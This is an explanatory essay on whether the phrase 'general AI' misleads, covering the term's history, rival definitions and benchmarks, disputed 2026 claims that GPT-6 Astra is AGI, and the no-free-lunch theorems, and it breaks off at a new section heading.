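# Whether the phrase "general AI" misleads, and what general puzzle solving would demonstrate

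## What do people mean by "general AI"?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, which handles one task, such as playing chess, or a small set of tasks. The leading AI companies name AGI as their goal, and since at least 2023 some people in the industry have said it already exists.

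Whether the phrase "general AI" misleads depends a good deal on the word "general", which can mean at least three things. It can describe breadth of ability, which is a matter of degree, so one system can be more general than another without either being fully general. It can describe a single machine that does everything, rather than a collection of specialised programs that together do the same. Or it can describe a point that AI reaches on a particular date, after which the work is finished. AI can be general in one of these senses and not in another. A company with two hundred good narrow products has breadth without a single machine, and a single machine could keep getting broader for decades without becoming general on any particular day. Someone who hears that a company "is building general AI" cannot tell which sense the speaker means, and the speaker may not have decided.

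The ambiguity turns up in careful writing too. *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Bengio, 2024) opens with the growing capabilities of "general-purpose AI systems", which already existed. The next sentence uses "Artificial General Intelligence" only for human-level ability over a broad spectrum of cognitive skills, which did not exist. Both usages are acceptable, but a hurried reader will miss that together they make the same 2024 chatbot a general-purpose system and not a general intelligence.

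The finishing line is the least clearly defined of these ideas. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Two years later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. It was published by the AGI Society, a nonprofit that runs an annual research conference on the subject. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls the term "something of a Rorschach test", which seems fair on this evidence.

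People also confuse how broad a system is with how good it is. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats these as two separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general but weak, since they would attempt almost any task but could barely construct an argument. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" really mean superintelligence, AI well beyond human level, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. Neither superintelligence nor consciousness has much to do with how broad a system is.

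### Models, benchmarks and puzzles

A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion of them. To train a model, developers feed it data and keep changing the parameters until the relation between its inputs and outputs is close to the pattern in the data. Bennett classes this as "approximation", a useful term because the result is a good fit to the data, not a set of rules that somebody wrote down. Language models are trained on text, and their basic training task is to predict the next word.

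Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's argument that predicting text only looks as narrow as playing chess. Nobody can predict text well without picking up grammar and a great deal about the world, the argument goes, so a model that masters the task can then do things nobody trained it to do. The training task alone is therefore a poor guide to how general a system is, even if one doesn't accept everything Agüera y Arcas builds on this. A system's generality depends on the range of tasks it can handle after training, including tasks its makers did not prepare it for.

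Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure that range. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems take the same test. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares benchmarks to student exams, and they share a weakness, since a student who has seen the questions can do well without understanding anything. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could answer more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had also paid for the development of that benchmark and had access to its test data while building o3. The model may have solved the problems without any benefit from that access, but the score could not establish that. The standard precaution is a held-out set, test tasks that the benchmark's owners keep secret so that nobody can train a system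 on them.

Performance also depends on the harness, which is the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and gives it tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which the system has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal with no written instructions. The AGI Society notes that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with one that carried the model's reasoning over from one request to the next. So a claim that "the AI" can or cannot do something is often a claim about a model and its harness together. This blurs the idea of general AI as a single machine, because it is not obvious whether the harness counts as part of it.

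A puzzle is a self-contained problem with a checkable solution and a method that the solver must find. Long division has a checkable answer, but it isn't a puzzle for anyone who has learned the procedure, and sudoku gradually stops being one for someone who does it every day. Whether something is a puzzle therefore depends partly on what the solver already knows, which makes the definition hard to apply to a model that has read a large share of the internet.

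A puzzle family is a set of puzzles that share a format and the ideas needed to solve them. Sudokus are one family and crosswords are another. The original ARC puzzles, which the computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019, are a third. Each gives a few examples of coloured squares on a grid, and the solver has to work out the pattern and produce the next grid. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that there is nothing general about ARC and called it "so specific and weird". That is a fair criticism of any single family. General puzzle solving would be the ability of one system to solve new puzzles from many families, including families it had never seen.

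### Where the phrase came from

The ambition to build general AI is older than the phrase. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) called for a two-month study by ten men in the summer of 1956. It was based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", and its goal was machines that would use language, form concepts, improve themselves and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". The word "general" was unnecessary because breadth was already the aim, and within a few years a program was named the General Problem Solver. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observes that researchers adopted "artificial intelligence" quickly and easily without formally defining it, so some of the vagueness of "AGI" comes from the older term.

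The field was still confident in 1970, when Marvin Minsky, one of its founders, predicted machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight" (quoted in Scientific American). His list is still a decent sketch of what breadth would involve. But the work proved much harder than the founders had expected, funders lost patience, and by the 1990s most researchers had turned to separate problems, such as speech recognition, where they could measure progress and sell the results.

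Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the emblem of that period. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* now lists the win as one of several examples of narrow superhuman intelligence. Deep Blue played by search, working through possible sequences of moves and replies within the rules of chess and picking the most promising. It did this better than any living person, but this ability would not have helped it play draughts.

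The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" dates from the same year, and it comes from outside AI research. Mark Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology, was worried about arms races. If machines could design and build weapons with no people involved, Gubrud argued, rival states would come under pressure to strike first. The argument needed a term for AI that could stand in for people throughout a war economy, and *Nanotechnology and International Security* defines one. Advanced artificial general intelligence meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and fit for almost any job in industry or the military that would otherwise need a human mind. The examples run from managing a mine to planning a battle. (Science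 News puts the coining of the term in the mid-20th century, but that fits "artificial intelligence", which the Dartmouth proposal used, and not the longer phrase.)

Two details of Gubrud's definition have aged well. Gubrud wrote that such systems need not be "conscious" or have any other ability that their job does not require. Gubrud also expected that real systems would probably be only roughly like people, would develop through "varied and unexpected forms", and would bypass human equivalence. The first person known to have used "AGI" therefore did not treat human-level ability as a finishing line.

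Gubrud's remark about consciousness also separates AGI from "strong AI", an older term that some people still treat as a synonym. In philosophy, strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind; John Searle named the view in order to attack it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used the same term for AI with broad, human-level abilities. So if Searle was right, a system could be strong in Kurzweil's sense and have no mind. AGI usually refers to what a system can do, whether or not it has a mind.

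This confusion was one reason for wanting a new term. *Who coined the term "AGI"?* is a first-hand account by Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people. He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. He thought "strong AI" was unsuitable because Searle had a prior claim on it, and because its opposite, "weak AI", was an insulting name for a chess program as good as Deep Blue. He also liked that the new phrase recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence that psychologists infer because people who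 do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) say they "christen" a previously unnamed body of work, which they distinguish from "run-of-the-mill" AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. They were therefore naming a research programme, and they had a stake in it as the chief architects of one of the projects the book describes. Goertzel remembers the book as appearing in 2005, but its publication date is 2007.

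The term was also a protest. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks, as with Deep Blue, and wanted to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, remembers the term as "a pejorative". Bryson thinks it wrongly split the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time, since some of the supposedly frivolous work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance the whole field. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, supports Bryson's point about the history. It was a narrow system, and it combined the kind of search used in the Deep Blue era with the trained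 networks that now dominate AI.

The protesters were not respectable at first. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in those years was considered "a nutcase". As late as August 2010, Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, hesitated on a San Francisco stage before saying "AGI", according to a profile on the website of SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Within about fifteen years, the phrase had gone from an embarrassment to the stated aim of some of the richest companies in the world. Its meaning had also narrowed, and no longer included Minsky's example of a machine that can grease a car. Mitchell says that as robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, the common definitions dropped physical tasks and covered only mental ones, and then only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

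Goertzel calls the word "general" "problematic" because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, though some systems can still be more general than others. He told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". On this reading, generality means breadth and comes in degrees, so an announcement that AGI has arrived is hard to interpret, because a system could always be broader.

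Discussions of "general AI" involve two separate questions. The first is whether the phrase describes what developers are building. That depends on definitions, plans and products, and no test score can settle it. The second is what solving puzzles of every kind would prove about an AI system's generality, which has to be tested by experiment. Answering one question does not answer the other. "General AI" could be a poor name for what OpenAI and Google make even if a well-chosen set of puzzles measured breadth well. Developers could also be building the single general machine that the phrase suggests, and its puzzle scores might still show little beyond skill at puzzles.

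## Does the phrase make several different goals look like one?

OpenAI alone has used at least three definitions of AGI. Its 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Elsewhere the company has written of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, a major partner, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI only when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. These are different targets, because one hugely popular product could earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most jobs, and a machine smarter than most people might never make a profit.

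### What each definition would measure

The charter's definition concerns paid work. A test of it would give AI systems and experienced people the same tasks, drawn from most of the jobs in an economy, and compare how well they do them. OpenAI's own benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), takes a similar approach. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience.

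The work this definition covers changes as AI improves. If AI makes translation almost free, translation stops being very valuable economically, and "most economically valuable work" comes to mean whatever AI has not yet made cheap. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition also contains a value judgement, because wages, regulation and social habit decide what counts as valuable, and they undervalue care and ethical judgement. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued similarly in a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema that once intelligence means whatever markets will pay for, a machine can be "superhuman" simply by producing more saleable output than a person. This seems right as a criticism of the word "intelligence", but it doesn't undermine the economic target itself, since mass automation would matter whatever anyone called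 it.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, reviews nine earlier definitions and then replaces the single threshold with a grid, with narrow and general systems along one side and grades of performance along the other. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" means the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. Below all of these is "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, where the paper places the chatbots of 2023. ChatGPT therefore already counted as AGI, of the weakest grade. How good a system is, and over how wide a range of tasks, is a better question than whether it is AGI, but it takes much more work to answer, because somebody has to choose the tasks and find skilled adults for comparison.

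*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which results rise and fall together. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total and divides into smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each. Testers adapt the tasks that psychologists give to people, judge how much of each part the system can do, and add up the marks,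 with a total of 100% counting as AGI.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning, 4 for working memory, and 0 for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skill and specialised job knowledge. They describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and don't offer the score as a forecast of automation.

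The equal weights are an obvious weak point. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system with 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories. Its speed adds nine points to the total, and its missing memory costs no more than any other gap would. Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps the ten abilities but replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages, in which an exponent *p* controls how heavily the weak spots count. With each ability score *a* running from 0 to 1, the formula is:

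AGI*ₚ* = ((*a*₁*ᵖ* + *a*₂*ᵖ* + … + *a*₁₀*ᵖ*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. When *p* is one half, the same ten scores give about 49%. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Depending on the exponent, then, GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, and people who disagreed about which could still agree completely about what it was able to do.

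The psychological approach has one advantage over its rivals, which is that psychologists fixed the list of abilities in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the inconvenient ones after seeing a result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades families of AGI definitions by how well they could settle a dispute, rates the approach highly for this reason. But the paper also notes that covering ten areas does not show that a system can cope with unfamiliar conditions.

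*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition centers on coping with the unfamiliar, so what a system already knows doesn't count. A machine that had never encountered contract law, but learned it as fast as a good law student, would do well by this standard even though it would be useless to a law firm on its first day. The firm would be better off with a machine that had absorbed every contract ever written but could learn nothing further, although that machine would be a worse candidate for AGI.

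### Why the differences began to matter

People used the term for years without worrying much about how its definitions differed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in a 2026 essay that this was reasonable at the time. Suppose AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, or from preschool to a PhD. Machines that could do most jobs, machines with a full set of human mental abilities, and machines that learned as quickly as people do would all have arrived at about the same time, so the choice of definition would hardly have changed the date.

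Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when every working system was narrow, all of these ideas were far off, and a vague word was enough to refer to them. Progress since then has been uneven, with systems far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Today's systems satisfy some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so the word no longer identifies a particular goal. Toner notes that serious people announced that AGI had been achieved in April 2025, in December 2025 and again in February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

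GPT-5's ten scores fit this account well. If progress had been even, the scores would have risen more or less together, but they range from 0 to 10.

The argument does depend on how long the gaps last. If AI were to meet every serious definition within two or three years, the vagueness would matter only briefly, and Toner's essay doesn't show that the gaps will last longer. It does show that the milestones have different consequences. Toner suggests that people who expect AI to transform the world name the milestone they have in mind, and lists some candidates: AI that does all AI research, which could set off very rapid further progress; AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent job losses; AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips, and so could do without them; and AI with moral status. Somebody who hears "AGI" might be thinking of any of these, and they call for quite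 different preparations.

Toner's suggestion for the longer run is less convincing. Toner proposes "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, but admits that this term is also vague, though what it describes is still distant. By the essay's own reasoning, the term will stop being useful once AI gets close to that point.

### Six traps

Toner would retire the term "AGI", while Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, sixteen researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits, want AI research to stop using AGI as a guiding goal. They describe six traps in how researchers set goals and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

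One problem that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe is the illusion of consensus, in which people appear to share a goal because they share a term. In their view, when AGI comes up in the press, research papers or marketing, the writers usually repeat claims about it without asking what it means. They think this apparent agreement does harm because it keeps people from arguing over which goals deserve the money and talent. They don't object to disagreement itself.

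Generality debt takes its name from "technical debt", the programmer's term for shortcuts that create more work later. A developer who promises a general system can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how to test it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including handling a wide variety of tasks, being trainable for any task, coping with data unlike the training data, accepting several kinds of input, and merely doing something that surprises people. A system can be general in some of these senses but not others. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which a product advertised for every purpose doesn't have. Benchmarks meant to measure overall ability tend to be collections of separate tasks, which may not match what users want done.

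Another trap is bad science. If nobody has said what AGI is, a researcher can call almost any good result a step towards it, and no result can count against that claim. Researchers also presume value-neutrality when they treat the choice of goal as a technical matter, though it is partly political. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for the trap of letting incentives or luck decide what the field pursues. Their examples are the economic definition in OpenAI's charter and the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which they suspect the ARC benchmarks encourage. The last trap is exclusion. The people AI affects, experts in other disciplines and researchers without enormous computers have little say in the goals, and they probably would not have chosen a profit target of $100 billion.

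These problems make an uneven case against the phrase. Benchmark chasing and the cost of computing would remain problems even if the vocabulary changed. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues present them as existing problems that talk of AGI makes worse, and they give examples but don't measure how much worse. The illusion of consensus and generality debt, however, depend on the words themselves. If the phrase does blur several goals together, the blurring should be visible when somebody announces that the goal has been reached.

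### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman telling reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified as AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes that reply and predicts, plausibly, that the headlines would all go to another remark from the briefing, "Welcome to the AGI era."

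In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise. He said the model that crossed most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. Information Age reported that Sam Altman had gone further shortly before, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

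Jensen Huang was less guarded, writing on 6 September that AGI had arrived. But Fortune (2026) reported that in March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. Fridman's unusual test was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang's two statements are compatible only if the meaning of "AGI" changed in between, and he did not say what the new meaning was.

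Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the announcement, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as also complaining of "no evidence and no definitions".

The AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing Astra's published results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The list starts with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It also includes the coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it must do the jobs people are paid to do. The Society found no generally accepted test among them. Its only evidence on the imitation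 game came from earlier GPT models. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but a middling 41.4% on AutomationBench, which consists of business workflows. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

The Society also pointed out that a company's newly released system does not automatically have the abilities of its other systems. At around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

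Critics of the companies can benefit from a loosely defined term too. One test on the Society's list comes from Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They named ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread, quotes a post in which Marcus wrote that no AI had yet done any of them, as far as he knew, and that he would like to see how Astra did. Forrester's analysts thought this was unfair because Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI* and had moved from that definition to a set of tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence.

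| Definition or test | What a system must do | GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Learn any human skill as efficiently as people | Met for efficiency inside the test games, not shown for other skills |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown, and related evidence points the other way |
| OpenAI's other wording | Be "generally smarter than humans" | Cannot be settled as worded |
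| *Levels of AGI* | Reach a percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of tasks | No grade possible from the launch results |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten mental abilities | No score in the launch results |
| Marcus and Brundage | Complete eight of ten set tasks | Open at launch, though Marcus knew of no earlier AI that had completed any |

Astra came closest to meeting ARC Prize's definition. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the game levels. But the games have fixed rules and fixed goals, and the definition's phrase "any skill a human can" covers much more. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

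OpenAI offered the least evidence on the charter's definition, though it ought to have been the natural one for the company to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes no GDPval score, which TechRepublic called odd. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran its own version of GDPval and put Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under Elo, the rating system used in chess, a gap of that size means Astra would win roughly 44 of every 100 direct comparisons with Sol, so the drop was small. Astra also took about half as many turns per task as Sol, which may mean that it did less work on each one. On a different test, of projects lasting several weeks, Astra gained about 90 points. These ratings compare models only with each other, so they do not show whether Astra outperforms people.

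Evidence about complete paid projects is scarcer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system, Anthropic's Fable 5, fully automated 15.8% of a set of freelance projects, about double the next best result. The rate was rising fast but was still far below "most", and the results did not include Astra.

The published results aren't enough to place Astra on DeepMind's grid either, because OpenAI compares it almost entirely with other models and the grid needs comparisons with skilled adults. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at. He is probably right, but it's unclear whether such a failure would refute OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" claim. Johnson asked which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools and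 memory, and OpenAI's wording doesn't specify any of these.

Memory is the clearest example of how two definitions can lead to different judgments of the same machine. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes and search earlier work that no longer fits in its context window, the text a model can take in at once. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether memory sits in the model's parameters or in a scratchpad, provided the system can learn from you and adapt. Reynolds describes large context windows and external retrieval as ways to fake persistence. Up to ten percentage points of an AGI score depend on whether Astra's method counts as storing long-term memories, and no further experiment on Astra would settle that. Brockman's view is surely the sensible one for an employer who only wants the work done, but someone who wants to know whether the machine has the mental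 abilities of a person has reason to prefer Reynolds's.

### Contested words that still work

Disagreement over a definition doesn't by itself make a word misleading. Biologists have several definitions of "species" and still understand each other, because the definitions classify most animals the same way. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept the general point. They note that privacy and fairness are also contested ideas, and that arguing about what privacy means helps people adapt the idea to new technology.

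They also present the best counterargument, which is that researchers should keep AGI as the goal and define it better. Their main example is *Levels of AGI*, because it separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. They admit they cannot rule out that this approach could work. They reply first that people are drawn to AGI because they want a single unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. This seems weak against *Levels of AGI*, since a grid of levels is hardly a single vision. They also reply that the public expects so much from the words "intelligence" and "general" that careful definitions cannot limit those expectations. Brockman's briefing partly supports this, since "Welcome to the AGI era" ended up in the headlines even though he hedged repeatedly.

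A stronger defence of the term is that it already applies. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued this in "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", an essay published in Noema in October 2023. They thought breadth was the important threshold, and that the leading language models had crossed it because they could discuss almost any topic. In their view the models' many faults didn't stop them from being general, just as slowness didn't stop the first general-purpose electronic computers from being general. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a similar case in a comment for Nature. Everyone accepts that people have general intelligence, they argue, yet no person is good at everything and every person makes mistakes. General intelligence therefore cannot require perfection or mastery of every field, and they say it shouldn't require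 a human kind of mind. They argue that it requires breadth with enough depth, and that current AI has both by the standards we apply to each other.

This argument shows that critics often hold AI to a standard they would never apply to a colleague. The hard part is deciding what counts as "enough". Reynolds sees GPT-5's zero for storing memories as disqualifying, while a defender could answer that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent. Both positions are coherent, and the word "general" doesn't settle which is right. If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI already exists, though, the companies that name it as their goal must be aiming at something else. Toner would agree with that much, having said that ChatGPT was "general" in a meaningful way in 2022.

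The comparison with "species" fails here because biologists' definitions mostly agree on the cases in front of them, while definitions of AGI disagree about the most capable systems in use, which are the ones people want to discuss. That disagreement makes it easy to be misled, but there is less evidence that people actually are. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples of careless use but do not report what readers concluded from it. People with a lot at stake have often protected themselves. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly wrote a sum of money into their contract, and Marcus was asking for definitions within hours of Huang's post.

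When a speaker defines "AGI", the term works about as well as most technical terms. People who hear only the announcement are at risk of being misled. An investor or a school-leaver who reads that AGI has arrived may conclude that machines can now do most jobs better than people. That reader has assumed the charter's definition, though the announcement gave none. As of September 2026, no published test of Astra supported that conclusion.

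## Can any intelligence be fully general?

The definitions of AGI in use all have some limit, such as paid work or the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. The word "general" has no such limit, and some well-known objections to AGI are based on its widest meaning, the ability to solve every possible problem. Researchers have known since the 1990s that nothing can have that ability. The implication for AI is less obvious, because people can't solve every possible problem either.

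### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search problems. Each problem has a finite set of points with hidden values, and the searcher checks one point after another, looking for a good value. A search method is any rule for choosing the next point based on what the searcher has seen so far. Wolpert and Macready proved that all methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. Averaged over all these problems, walking uphill is no better for finding the highest point in a landscape than walking downhill or picking points at random.

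A case with three points is small enough to check this claim by hand. Call the points A, B and C, and let each have a value of 0 or 1, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible problems. The goal is to find a 1 in as few looks as possible. A fixed method checks A, then B, then C, regardless of the values. An adaptive method starts at C, then checks B if C was 1 or A if C was 0, and checks the remaining point last.

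| Values at A, B, C | Fixed method finds | Looks needed for a 1 | Adaptive method finds | Looks needed for a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | no 1 exists | 0, 0, 0 | no 1 exists |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
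| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The two methods do well on different problems, but each needs eleven looks in total over the seven problems that contain a 1.

The same is true of any method that never checks a point twice. Whichever point it checks first, four of the eight problems have a 0 there and four have a 1. Suppose the value is 0. At either remaining point, two of the four problems still possible have a 0 and two have a 1, so it makes no difference which point is checked next. The last check separates the remaining two problems. Each of the eight possible sequences of results therefore comes from exactly one problem, and any score that depends only on the sequence has the same average for every method. The argument also works for larger sets, because the values already found never rule out any value at an unchecked point.

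The theorem also has a version for learning. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict from previous mornings whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. A rule that expects more of the same therefore does no better on average across the eight histories than a rule that expects the opposite.

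### Why regularities matter

All of this depends on giving every possible problem the same weight. Suppose that in the three-point case the values never go down between A and C, so that only 000, 001, 011 and 111 can occur. The adaptive method now finds a 1 on its first look whenever there is one, while the fixed method needs two looks on average. The four excluded problems would have cancelled this advantage, because on them the adaptive method needs eight looks in total and the fixed method needs five.

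In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe exactly when the tie holds for equally likely problems. The set of problems must be closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a problem, it also contains every problem made by shuffling that problem's values among the points. The set of non-decreasing problems is not closed, since it contains 001 but not 100. Igel and Toussaint argue that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed either. That is easy to believe, because neighbouring points on a real landscape tend to have similar heights, and a random shuffle would destroy the hills. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) makes the related point that the set of all possible functions is enormous and includes many "unnatural" ones that would never arise in real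 problems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a more fundamental criticism. They argue that treating all histories as equally likely assumes that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, even after a thousand tasty breakfasts, the chance that the next one will be tasty is still one half. Past experience doesn't help anyone predict the future, so it is unsurprising that all learners perform equally well.

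Wolpert and Macready accepted that real problems are not uniformly distributed, but argued that the existence of regularities doesn't justify any particular method unless somebody knows what they are and builds them into it. They also showed that methods again perform equally well when averaged over all possible kinds of regularity. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that giving every kind equal weight needs defending as much as giving every problem equal weight, and that Wolpert hasn't defended it. Wolpert's later account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), also discusses "free lunch" results, in which one algorithm does have an advantage over another from the start.

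A weaker claim holds despite these objections, and it is the important one for general AI. Any rule that learns from data alone does badly in some situation where a different rule does well. Every such rule must have an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some patterns over others, and in some worlds that leaning is wrong. This claim doesn't require any assumption about how likely the worlds are.

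The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a fully general learner, in the strictest sense, can't exist. But people learn with inductive biases, and they still become doctors, farmers and chess players. The theorems therefore can't rule out a system as broad as a human being, and most definitions of AGI require no more breadth than that.

### Giving simple worlds more weight

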